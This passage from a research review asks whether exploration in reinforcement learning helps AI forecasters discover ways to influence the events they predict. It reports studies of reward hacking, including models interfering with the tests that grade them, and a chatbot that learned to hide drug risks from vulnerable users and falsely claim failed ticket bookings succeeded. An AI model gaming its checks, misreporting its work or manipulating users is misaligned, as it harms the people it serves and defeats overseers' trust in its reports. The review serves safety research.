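MERCI measures the novelty of reasoning, and its theory applies only to tasks that don't involve the outside world. In a maths problem, writing a token simply adds it to the text, so only the reward is uncertain. When a forecaster sends an email, what happens next also depends on the person who reads it, and the theory has no term for that uncertainty. MERCI's filter for irrelevant content might also remove the bonus from actions that influence outcomes. Zhang and colleagues filter out computer code for maths, and a developer who adapted the method to forecasting might filter out emails too.

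#### Unusual internal representations

Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty with the model's own internal representations. They average the activity of the model's last layer over a whole response, which gives a vector h, and compare it with the vectors of the other responses to the same prompt:

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The sum runs over all responses in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. In a simple case, this works like a count. If 15 responses have the same vector of length 1, each gets a bonus of about 1/15, while a sixteenth response whose vector is at right angles to theirs gets about 1.

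On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO did in 256.

This method measures novelty using an average over the content of each whole response, which may include its reasoning as well as its wording. It might not work well for agents. Li and colleagues found that, under the same kind of average, their agents' successful and failed rollouts overlapped heavily, more than in other language-model tasks. If a forecaster's rollout consisted mostly of searches and reasoning, a short email would barely change its average.

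| Bonus | What counts as new | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Dai and colleagues) | Words | AIME 2025 accuracy from 21.0% to 23.5% |
| Critic disagreement (Dai and colleagues) | Partial responses with an uncertain reward | AIME 2025 accuracy from 17.5% to 20.0% |
| Pseudo-counts (Zhang and colleagues) | Reasoning | AIME 2025 accuracy from 11.2% to 13.4% |
| Representations (Tuyls and colleagues) | Whole responses | 80 attempts on AIME 2024 match 256 with plain GRPO |

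These results come from different models and training settings, so they can't be used to rank the methods. According to the survey, there is also no shared benchmark for rewards of this kind. None of the four bonuses measures new effects on the world. The survey also argues that most exploration methods for language models vary individual choices more than overall strategy.

### New behaviour or amplified behaviour?

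Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or mostly makes them more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. They usually test this by giving the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems that each solves at least once. If the original model catches up given enough attempts, training has probably amplified existing behaviour.

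Several results suggest amplification. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a benchmark it had not trained on. The original model solved 94.6% of the problems within 16 attempts, while the best trained version solved 88.5%, even with the novelty bonus. Cheng and colleagues' general-purpose model solved 88.8% of MATH500 benchmark problems within 16 attempts before training, but only 74.0% after training with GRPO and the entropy term. In the button game from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model that never sampled the winning sequence made no progress towards it.

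Other results suggest that exploration can produce new behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues applied the same method to a model specialised in maths, the share of MATH500 problems it solved within 16 attempts rose from 88.6% to 94.8%. On AIME 2025, MERCI with GRPO solved 60.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for the original model and 50.0% for GRPO alone. Tuyls and colleagues report that their bonus eliminated the loss of variety that lets original models catch up, and that the new responses were much less likely under the original model. More recently, Tai and colleagues argued that their restarted agent found research strategies that the collapsed agent could no longer reach, though the original model may have been able to reach them too.

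The evidence for new behaviour is weaker than the percentages suggest, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the gap between 53.3% and 60.0% is two problems. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given 256 attempts at a problem may sometimes get it right by luck. The losses on Spider and MATH500 come from larger tests. Novelty bonuses seem to preserve more of the original model's range than plain training does, and they may extend it somewhat on hard maths problems.

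Amplifying a rare behaviour could be enough to produce an outcome lever. A behaviour with a probability of 10^-5 per attempt has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 256 attempts, so a test of this size would almost certainly miss it in the original model. A training run with a million rollouts would sample it about ten times. If training then made it common, it would look new on this test, even though the original model could already produce it.

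### Would a learner ever try to tamper?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent need not end up seeking reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If an agent never tries tampering with its reward, training never reinforces tampering, however much reward it would have brought. Many proofs that reinforcement learning finds the highest-reward policy assume that the learner tries every action again and again, which no practical training run does.

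The policy gradient supports this argument, since it does not reinforce an action whose probability is zero. The same reasoning applies to actions that influence outcomes, though these differ from tampering. Tampering interferes with the reward process, whereas a forecaster that emails a decision-maker changes the event and leaves the scoring rule alone. Ordinary tasks may already include writing emails, so this kind of action may be closer to what a model normally does.

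One reply is that a model able to reason doesn't have to find a way to influence an outcome by accident. Its original training text contains many accounts of people who lobby, persuade and campaign. Asked to forecast a committee's decision, the model might write in its reasoning that a message to the chair could settle the matter. If it had this idea in 1% of rollouts and acted on it in 1% of those, the probability p of sending the message would be 10^-4 per rollout. A run with 2,048 rollouts per step would then sample the action after about five steps on average, without an exploration bonus. The model would also have an obvious reason to raise its forecast after sending the message, which GRPO requires when all rollouts in a group share one outcome.

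Exploration methods that only vary words may matter more in this situation. Once the idea is in the text, whether the model acts on it may depend on a few words. Suppose the model would act on it 0.1% of the time. If we consider only the choice between acting and not acting, an entropy bonus with α equal to β would raise this to about 3%, and a bonus a tenth as large would raise it to 0.19%.

The two positions therefore differ mainly over how likely a model is to propose and try an action that influences outcomes before training has rewarded one. Turner's argument is strongest for agents that start from random behaviour and for models that consistently treat forecasting as observation. The reply is strongest for capable models with tools that act on the world. A model may also limit what it samples by avoiding actions it expects training to reinforce.

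### What trained forecasters sample

Exploration gives today's trained forecasters little opportunity to discover actions that influence outcomes. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained in 2025 and the agents in *AlphaBet* learned from resolved questions. The agents in *FutureWorld* face open questions, but they only search for information and submit a forecast. In all these systems, a rollout consists of search queries, reasoning and a probability, so more exploration would produce different searches, different arguments and more scattered forecasts.

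Of these, the probability is the one the model can vary with the least loss of reward. Random scatter with a standard deviation of ten percentage points lowers the average Brier reward by only 0.01, since the expected loss rises by the variance. If a developer published forecasts during training and people reacted to them, the model would be trying out different values of something that might influence the outcome in every rollout, without any new tool or unusual plan.

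A language model can take an action such as sending an email only if it has a tool for it. Adding that tool to a model that forecasts live events would expand the range of actions it could explore, even if the developer left its exploration settings unchanged.

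## What have experiments found when a predictor can affect its own data?

When people act on published forecasts, a forecaster can discover a way to influence the outcome just by varying the number it publishes. Whether it then learns to publish the number that scores best depends on the training method. In an early online debate about self-fulfilling forecasts, AI safety researchers argued that testing many random predictors and keeping the best would favour forecasts that make the world easier to predict, while improving one predictor by small gradient steps might not.

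Suppose an event has a 30% chance if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 30% and 95% both match the resulting probability, but their average scores are −0.21 and −0.0475. If a supervised learner starts at 40%, the event happens 30% of the time, so its forecast moves down to 30% and stays there. A random search instead scores each candidate forecast on the outcomes that follow it. Any forecast above about 55% scores better than −0.21, and ten forecasts drawn at random would include at least one of these more than 99% of the time.

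Varied forecasts alone wouldn't help the supervised learner, because its training doesn't make better-scoring forecasts more common. The search also has to credit each forecast with the outcome that followed it.

### Two tests with a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of whether a learning algorithm picks up an incentive to change its own data.

In the first, a learner forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each if the learner doesn't try to influence them. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always forecasting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always forecasting just over 0.5 for the second number lowers the total to 1.25, because the error on that number rises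 from 1 to 1.25 while the error on the first drops from 1 to 0. The learner is supposed to forecast well without influencing the data, so a forecast above 0.5 for the second number counts as a failure.

In the second test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
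| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 off the next one. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation stands in for influence on future data, because its benefit comes only in the next round. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

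Plain training passed both tests. Gradient descent almost never held the second forecast above 0.5, and a simple policy-gradient learner defected.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. At regular intervals, the program ranked the learners by their loss or reward on the interval's last step, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then randomly adjusted every learner's learning rate. The copies inherited what the originals had learned. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures, although the loss and the rewards had not changed.

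### How a population explores

Population-based training doesn't add random actions. It explores because its learners differ, and it keeps the differences that score well.

In the forecasting test, ordinary training noise can produce those differences. If each update moves a forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest observation, the forecast for the second number varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23 and is above 0.5 about 1.5% of the time. A single learner's forecast soon drifts back. With many learners, the discovery formula for rare levers applies, with the number of learners replacing the number of rollouts. At any moment, the chance that at least one forecast is above 0.5 is 14% with 10 learners, 77% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000.

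Once at least one learner has the habit, selection can spread it quickly. If a learner stays in the top fifth and the program chooses at random which of the top fifth to copy, that learner is copied once per round on average. In a population of 1,000, one such learner and its descendants could number about 200 after eight rounds.

The length of the interval matters because ordinary training works against selection. At the same learning rate, a forecast of 0.6 falls on average to 0.54 after one update and 0.21 after ten, so a short interval lets the program copy the forecast before training has corrected it.

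Population-based training led to cooperation even when the interval was a single step. This is harder to explain, because an interval that short cannot include a delayed benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training method picks up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it is probably in a situation that gives high rewards.

They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 and the program copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because its previous move was to defect. In the round after that, both earn −0.5 because both have defected before. The cooperators still earn 0, so the program starts copying them instead.

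To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient loop that maximised total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is enough to reveal the incentive, but it can't fully explain the results of population-based training.

Developers who choose between saved versions of a forecaster by their accuracy on live events are running a small selection process of this kind. Suppose each version forecasts its own 100 events like the one in the running example, so that luck gives its average reward a standard error of about 0.01. A version that always pulled the lever would gain 0.1925 and would almost certainly be chosen. A version that pulled it 1% of the time would gain 0.0019, which is too little to affect the choice. Selection at this scale therefore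 favors pulling the lever only when one of the versions already does it often.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. With ten learners and ten copies, each learner takes one step in a copy, then moves to the next. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place. Population-based training compares learners with one another, so helping a competitor lowers a learner's relative score.

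In both tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping resembles a GRPO group that shares one real event, where every rollout benefits from a change, but it goes further by giving the benefit to a different learner. It needs several copies of the environment that don't affect one another. Developers can arrange this in a simulator, but a real election or committee vote happens only once.

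### A recommender that changed its audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender predicts which type of article the reader will click and puts that type at the top of the page. Seeing it there makes all readers of the same type as the visitor more interested in such articles. Readers who like the articles they see also become more loyal to the site, so their type visits more often. The recommender is a small neural network trained by supervised learning, which doesn't by itself reward the network for changing readers.

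The researchers ran 20 pairs of trials, with and without selection. With selection, the program compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate. Accuracy improved faster with selection. The mix of visitors and their interests also changed faster, and readers' interests moved further from where they had started. Some change was inevitable because the simulation builds it in. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

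Selection might simply have sped up learning, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. The selected recommenders changed their audience less than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive.

The comparison can't fully separate cause from effect. An audience with one type of reader is easier to predict, so a recommender may be above 60% partly because it has already changed its audience. The pattern also depended on the settings, appearing when the initial audience was roughly even and readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

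Context swapping didn't work here. It slowed learning when there was no selection, and made little difference to how much the readers changed when there was. Each copy of the site had developed its own audience, so a recommender that moved between copies had to make different predictions in each one.

### Cooperation by mistake

One learner in the prisoner's dilemma sometimes cooperated without any selection. It explored by taking random actions, but this exploration did not cause the cooperation by revealing a delayed benefit.

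The learner used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value, here the average of all rewards that had followed that action. The learner chose the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and picked at random the other 10%. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time.

This happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the learner with an artificial memory of earning −0.5 for defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

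The rewards in the game show what the random actions would teach it. A learner with two actions and 10% random choices takes its favoured action 95% of the time. If its favourite never changed, the average rewards would be:

| Favoured action | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in both rows, so comparing rewards from random actions correctly shows that it is better, as long as the learner's favoured action stays the same. The learner goes wrong because it averages rewards over periods when it favoured different actions. It collects most of its cooperation rewards while it favours cooperating, at about −0.05 each, and most of its defection rewards while it favours defecting, at about −0.45 each. Whenever defecting looks better, the learner switches to it, earns 0.5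 once and then mostly −0.5, until cooperating looks better again.

The reported estimates fit this account. In the runs that failed, both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the runs that passed, they were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to the second row of the table. The failures persisted even when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but context swapping prevented them in every run.

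More random actions should weaken the effect. If the learner always chose at random, its previous move would be unrelated to its current one, and the averages would be −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that random actions help a predictor discover influence, but it suggests a separate risk for forecasters that learn from data pooled across many versions of their policy. Such a forecaster might credit a habit with favourable conditions that the habit had created.

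### Publishing forecasts as experiments

Researchers who study performative prediction often want a model to take its own influence into account, so they have designed exploration for this purpose. They call a model's average loss on the data that arises once it is in use its performative risk. The distinction that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw between learning and steering splits this risk into two parts:

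performative risk of θ = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ is the current model, θ is a possible replacement, and D(φ) and D(θ) are the data each produces. The first part is the new model's loss under present conditions, and the part in square brackets is the change in loss from steering.

In the running example, the current model leaves the event alone and forecasts 60%, for a loss of 0.24. The replacement pulls the lever and forecasts 95%. Under present conditions, its forecast would lose 0.3625, so it looks worse than the current model. Pulling the lever then lowers its loss by 0.315, to 0.0475. Data collected under the current model can reveal the 0.3625 loss but not the 0.315 reduction.

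A developer who keeps retraining on recent data may settle on a model that is the best available for the data it produces, and never try a model with a lower performative risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can check whether a model is the best for the data it produces by examining that model alone. To find the model with the lowest performative risk, they usually have to explore how the world would respond to many others.

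#### Why random variation reveals influence

Even a long record of forecasts and outcomes may not reveal a forecaster's influence. Suppose a school system always gives pupils with poor attendance a low forecast of graduating. If those pupils then drop out, we can't tell from the record how much their attendance contributed and how much the forecast did. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that this problem arises in general when the forecast is a fixed function of the information about each person. Adding random variation to the forecasts solves it, because similar people then receive different forecasts, as in a randomised trial.

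One experiment used US census data with simulated outcomes that depended partly on the forecast. When the forecasts followed a fixed linear rule, a model that received them as an input made larger errors under a new forecaster than a model without them. Adding even a small amount of noise to the forecasts was enough for the model that received them to learn their effect.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the effect of forecasts can also be learned without random variation. Rounding the forecasts to a few values can work, because people just either side of a cut-off are nearly identical but receive different forecasts. Forecasts that depend on people's characteristics in a more complicated way than the outcomes do can work too. Both methods assume that the forecast's effect adds to the effects of everything else. A predictor could therefore learn about its influence from ordinary records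 without exploring, although less reliably.

Detecting such an effect takes only modest variation in the forecasts. In the earlier example, the public adds five points to an event's chance for every ten points added to a forecast of 60%. If published forecasts of many similar events varied with a standard deviation of ten points, about 380 outcomes would put the estimated effect two standard errors above zero.

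The variation would also leave the average reward unchanged. With this public, the average reward for a forecast of p is 0.1p − 0.3. This is linear in p, so forecasts above 60% gain as much as forecasts equally far below it lose. A policy-gradient learner that samples its forecasts produces this variation without a planned experiment. However, the public has to see the individual samples. If the developer publishes only the average of many samples, varying one of them hardly affects the outcome.

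#### Small steps and wide searches

In perturbation methods, the developer makes such comparisons deliberately by deploying slightly different versions of a model and moving towards whichever has the lower loss. In the example with the responsive public, forecasts of 55% and 65% receive average scores of −0.245 and −0.235, so the developer would raise the forecast.

In the example at the start of this section, the event's chance jumps to 95% once the forecast reaches 50%. A predictor that only tries small changes around a 30% forecast would never find that jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe bandit methods for such cases, which treat each possible model as an option with an unknown payoff and search the whole range.

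A bandit method can rule out some options without trying them. Suppose the developer knows that a 60% forecast leads to a 60% chance, and that each ten-point change in the forecast moves the chance by at most five points. A forecast of 10% could lower the chance only as far as 35%, so its loss would be at least 0.29. The developer can discard it because the 60% forecast has a loss of only 0.24. A forecast of 100% could raise the chance to 80% and cut the loss to 0.20, so it is worth trying. This kind of exploration concentrates on forecasts whose influence might reduce the loss, which makes it much more likely than random variation in wording to find a way to affect the outcome.

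#### A simulated forecaster that learned to steer

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, simulated a forecaster that searched for its own influence on a yes-or-no event. Its loss was squared error, as in the Brier score. In their main simulation, the event had a 70% chance of happening if people didn't respond to forecasts. Moving the forecast from 0% to 100% raised the chance from 59.5% to 74.5%.

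An accurate forecaster would keep publishing 70%, and the event would happen 70% of the time. The lowest loss comes from a forecast of about 74.3%, which raises the event's chance to about 70.6%. After some exploratory episodes, the simulated forecaster settled close to this forecast. It is nearly four points too high but reduces the loss only from 0.2100 to 0.2087, so exploration can lead a forecaster to distort its forecasts for a very small gain. If people responded more strongly to the forecast, both the gain and the distortion would be larger. Once moving the forecast from 0% to 100% shifts the event's chance by 50 points or more, the forecast with the lowest loss is always 0% or 100%, unless the event would otherwise be exactly 50/50.

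In a second simulation, the forecaster optimised over a long series of events. It published 0% or 100% at random for the first four steps, estimated how people responded and then published the forecast that was best according to its estimates. It also converged on the theoretical optimum. Extreme forecasts make people's response easier to detect. Switching between 0% and 100% changes the event's chance by 15 points, which can show up in a few samples of 100 outcomes, whereas switching between 65% and 75% would change it by only 1.5 points.

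The simulations show that a forecaster can learn how its forecasts influence the outcome from just a few exploratory ones. But Tsoy and colleagues gave the forecaster two things that a language model trained on Brier rewards would lack: an algorithm designed to optimise its influence, and the correct general form of the public's response.

Influence can also make the data harder to learn from. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how much worse a model can do on a whole population than on its training sample. These limits become looser as the model's predictions change the outcomes of more people.

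Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that most experiments in this field add an artificial response to an existing dataset, because people may take years to react and developers can observe the response only to the model they deploy.

### Learned influence over users and competitors

Two further experiments involve learners that influence others by trial and error, although neither learner makes forecasts.

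#### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned, 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and training made highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The only exploration came from random sampling of the model's text.

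The setting closest to an outcome lever involved simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It raised its reward by changing what users did, much as a forecaster could improve its score by persuading a decision-maker.

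In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give low ratings if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. This is closer to deceiving the person who gives the reward than to changing the event.

The original model rarely behaved in these ways, except in some of the conversations about harmful actions, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues suggest that the training method is good at finding small changes to harmless responses that raise the reward. A slightly more encouraging answer earns slightly better ratings, so the model can move gradually to open encouragement. Sending an email has no such intermediate steps, because a forecaster either sends it or doesn't. Once it sends emails regularly, though, it could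 gradually make them more persuasive.

The model also learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the population, while behaving normally with everyone else. The behaviour was still easy to sample, because a batch of 1,000 conversations contains about 20 such users. A forecaster could similarly learn to influence outcomes on only the few questions where it can, if those questions come up often enough in training.

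Williams and colleagues expect methods with better exploration to produce more effective manipulation, but they didn't test this by varying exploration. Their results show that ordinary sampling can be enough to find influential behaviour when it is close to what the model already does.

#### Pricing algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each algorithm based its choice on the firms' recent prices and received its own profit as the reward. It usually charged the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes charged a random one. The researchers varied how quickly the random choices became less frequent.

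The algorithms regularly learned to keep prices well above the competitive level, without communicating or receiving instructions to collude. If one firm cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. The threat of this punishment discouraged further cuts. Each algorithm had learned through trial and error to influence its competitors' future behaviour.

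Random pricing let the algorithms observe how competitors responded to a price cut, but they needed a lot of it. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of repetitions, partly because Q-learning updates the value of only one price in one situation at a time. With two firms, ten possible prices and a memory of one round, each algorithm has 1,000 values to learn, and it must revisit most of them many times as its competitor's behavior changes.

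High prices alone don't prove that an algorithm has learned to influence others. Algorithms with no memory of past choices can't punish anyone, yet Calvano and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which such algorithms restricted output even more than those that could punish. They suspect that the algorithms without memory had failed to learn the best strategy, a mistake similar to the one Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner made.

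The kind of exploration may help explain the difference. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) examine how the rate and form of exploration affect whether high prices reflect real collusion or faulty learning. In an earlier discussion paper, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano and colleagues compare algorithms that explore randomly with those that explore mechanically. They report that algorithms that explore randomly learn real collusion even when they update only the value of the price they charged.

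A forecaster has fewer opportunities to learn this kind of strategy. The pricing algorithms repeatedly faced the same competitors, took future profits into account and had data on how those competitors had responded to them. A forecaster that receives one reward per event, with no weight on later events, has no incentive to build up influence over time. A forecaster that repeatedly advises the same organisation, and earns reward over a long series of the organisation's decisions, is more like the pricing algorithms.

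## Do reward exploits appear sooner when training explores more?

Reward exploits tend to appear sooner when training draws more rollouts per prompt, but no published study seems to have tested whether an entropy bonus, a higher sampling temperature or a novelty reward makes a rare exploit appear sooner. A reward exploit is behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might get a faulty program accepted by interfering with the tests that grade it.

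Reward exploits are the closest measured case to a forecaster discovering an action that influences outcomes. A model rarely produces an exploit before training. When it does sample one, the exploit earns a high reward, and training makes it more common. Researchers can count exploits at every training step, so they can measure how long a model takes to find one separately from how long training takes to make it common.

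The comparison has limits, because a lever would probably spread more slowly than a coding exploit that started out equally rare. A coding exploit often works every time, earns its reward at once and affects only the rollout that contains it. A lever only changes the chance of an event, the score may arrive weeks later, and a whole group of rollouts may share the outcome. The model also needs no extra tool for a coding exploit, since it writes exploits in code just as it writes honest answers.

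### More rollouts per prompt

SimHack has the largest set of measurements. Deng and colleagues trained small Qwen models on coding problems in 325 runs, using 33 training recipes that differed in settings such as model size, learning rate, problem order and the number of rollouts per prompt. One loophole let the model interfere with the check on its program, and another rewarded programs that worked only on the examples in the question. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain an exploit.

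Exploit onset tended to come earlier with 32 or 64 rollouts per prompt than with 16, as the discovery formula for rare levers would suggest. But an entropy bonus changes how likely each rollout is to contain an exploit, while drawing more rollouts does not, at least at first. The listed settings include no entropy bonus, and the sampling temperature was always 0.7.

Those sampling settings made the models explore less than they would have if sampled from their unmodified probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the rarer one to about 0.14%. The program also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, which would remove the rarer token. The models still found exploits, so fairly ordinary word choices were enough to reach them.

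More rollouts also give each update more evidence. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt increases the batch from 256 to 1,024. A second study, *Steering RL Training*, suggests that this may matter more than faster discovery. It used the same kind of loophole with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which exploited it, or tried to, in 0.09% of rollouts before training. At that rate, the first try would appear after about 5 steps on average with 256 rollouts per step, and after fewer than 2 with 1,024. Yet exploits took 80 to 100 steps to become dominant. Quadrupling the rollouts would save only about three steps of searching, so any larger effect on onset would have to come from faster reinforcement.

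The learning rate also affects reinforcement. For one of Deng and colleagues' recipes, which used less than half the usual learning rate, the simulated and real onsets matched exactly. If exploits never reach half of the rollouts, they record the last training step as the onset, so the exact match suggests that exploits stayed below that level in these runs.

The starting exploit rate did not determine onset either. Some models that exploited more often before training took much longer to reach onset than models that had rarely done so. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of another five, they were off by 24% on average. Their simulator, which they fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, was off by 11%.

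The simulator tracks how often each problem produces a correct answer, an exploit or neither, and how training on one problem changes behaviour on the others. This helps explain why the most common faulty behaviour isn't always the one that spreads. With the second loophole, genuine but incorrect attempts often passed the visible examples. Programs that stored the answers to those examples were much rarer, but they came to dominate. Storing answers works on many problems, while a particular mistake may help on only one. Similarly, a forecaster might learn a tactic that influences the outcomes of many questions, such as contacting decision-makers, faster than one that influences a single event.

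#### The order of the problems

Exploits appeared earlier when training presented easy problems first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits.

GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the model can't solve honestly. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 passes by using an exploit, and the reward depends only on whether each rollout passes. The exploit's advantage is 3.9 if the other 15 rollouts fail, 0.9 if eight of them are correct, and zero if all 15 are correct.

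Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders that it predicted would delay exploitation. In real training, with the same sampling temperature and number of rollouts, exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. The share of answers that were correct and free of exploits before that point was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

### How rarity affects the wait

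The AI company Prime Intellect measured the effect of rarity more directly by planting its own exploits. In its *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word, which was different in each run.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
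|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.6% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

Training stopped after 100 steps, when "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still becoming more common. In this experiment, rarity delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. The results suggest that using exploration to raise an exploit's starting rate from 0.3% to 1.6% might bring the exploit forward by about 27 steps.

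With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" should have first appeared within about six steps on average. Here too, most of the delay came after the first discovery, while more examples turned up and training reinforced them.

The words differed not only in rarity but also in how easily they fit into a forest story. "Copper" fits easily, but the model had to write a different kind of story to include "Tuesday", and words such as "iron" became more common along with it. The lowest starting rates are also rough estimates, since they correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

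Prime Intellect then combined a hidden reward for the word "silver" with a visible reward for following rules such as avoiding commas. When the visible task was moderately difficult and the model could still improve at it, "silver" appeared in half of the responses after 77 steps. This took 47 steps when there was only one rule and the model already followed it, and 38 steps when the model had to follow every rule at once, which it almost never managed. The hidden reward had more effect when the model could learn little from the visible one.

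A forecaster might go through the same change. While its forecasts can still improve, training can raise its score by improving them or by teaching it to use the lever, and the two compete for each update. Once its forecasts match the true probabilities, as in the running example, it can raise its average score only by influencing the event.

Some exploits are initially too rare for a model to learn them in a run of practical length. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined training in which an AI judge decides whether an answer is correct. It tested the idea that exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples, so that doubling their frequency would halve the wait. Exploits occurred naturally too rarely for exploitation to begin, and control runs without seeded exploits showed none within 300 steps. Even if the judge had accepted every natural attempt, a run would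 have started with about 70 times less exposure than for any pattern that the models exploited first. An exploration method could matter most here, because it might determine whether a model finds an exploit at all.

### How a model produces its first exploits

A model can find an exploit without planning it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, searched the reasoning behind a 20-billion-parameter model's exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Early in training, the reasoning behind three of the four exploits it found contained no such words. Later, the words were missing for 62.5% of 56 exploits, and later still for only 16.7% of 192. EleutherAI concludes that the exploits looked accidental at first and deliberate only later.

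The model learned from written examples of other exploits, so reinforcement learning might produce a different pattern. A word search can also miss plans described in other words. Still, the result complicates the argument that a capable model would discover how to influence an outcome by reasoning about it. A forecasting agent might email a committee member only to ask whether a vote will go ahead, and the question might prompt the member to decide. Training could reinforce such emails before the agent wrote anything about influencing the vote.

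Accidental exploits also make the starting rate harder to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate it by beginning the model's reasoning with thoughts about exploiting the task. Early in training, the estimates were hundreds to about 100,000 times too low, because most exploits didn't start with such thoughts. A developer who looked only for deliberate attempts to influence an event could make the same mistake.

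#### Runs that needed hints

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on problems with planted loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested two ways of telling models about reward exploits. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the model not to use them, all four models still learned to exploit under most settings. In the other test, they trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, then gave no hints in the prompts. Two Olmo models learned to exploit, but neither of the two GPT-OSS models did.

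The models had learned about the exploits from the documents. When asked general questions about exploits, they mentioned the ones in the documents 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models not trained on the documents. But before reinforcement learning, the models that had learned about the exploits hardly ever used them without encouragement. A forecaster could likewise know a lot about lobbying and still almost never try it.

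In *Steering RL Training*, exploits became dominant in every observed run without a safeguard, even though the model received no hints or documents about them. How rare an exploit is depends on both the model and the loophole, so a result from one setup may not apply to another.

#### A few examples of cheating

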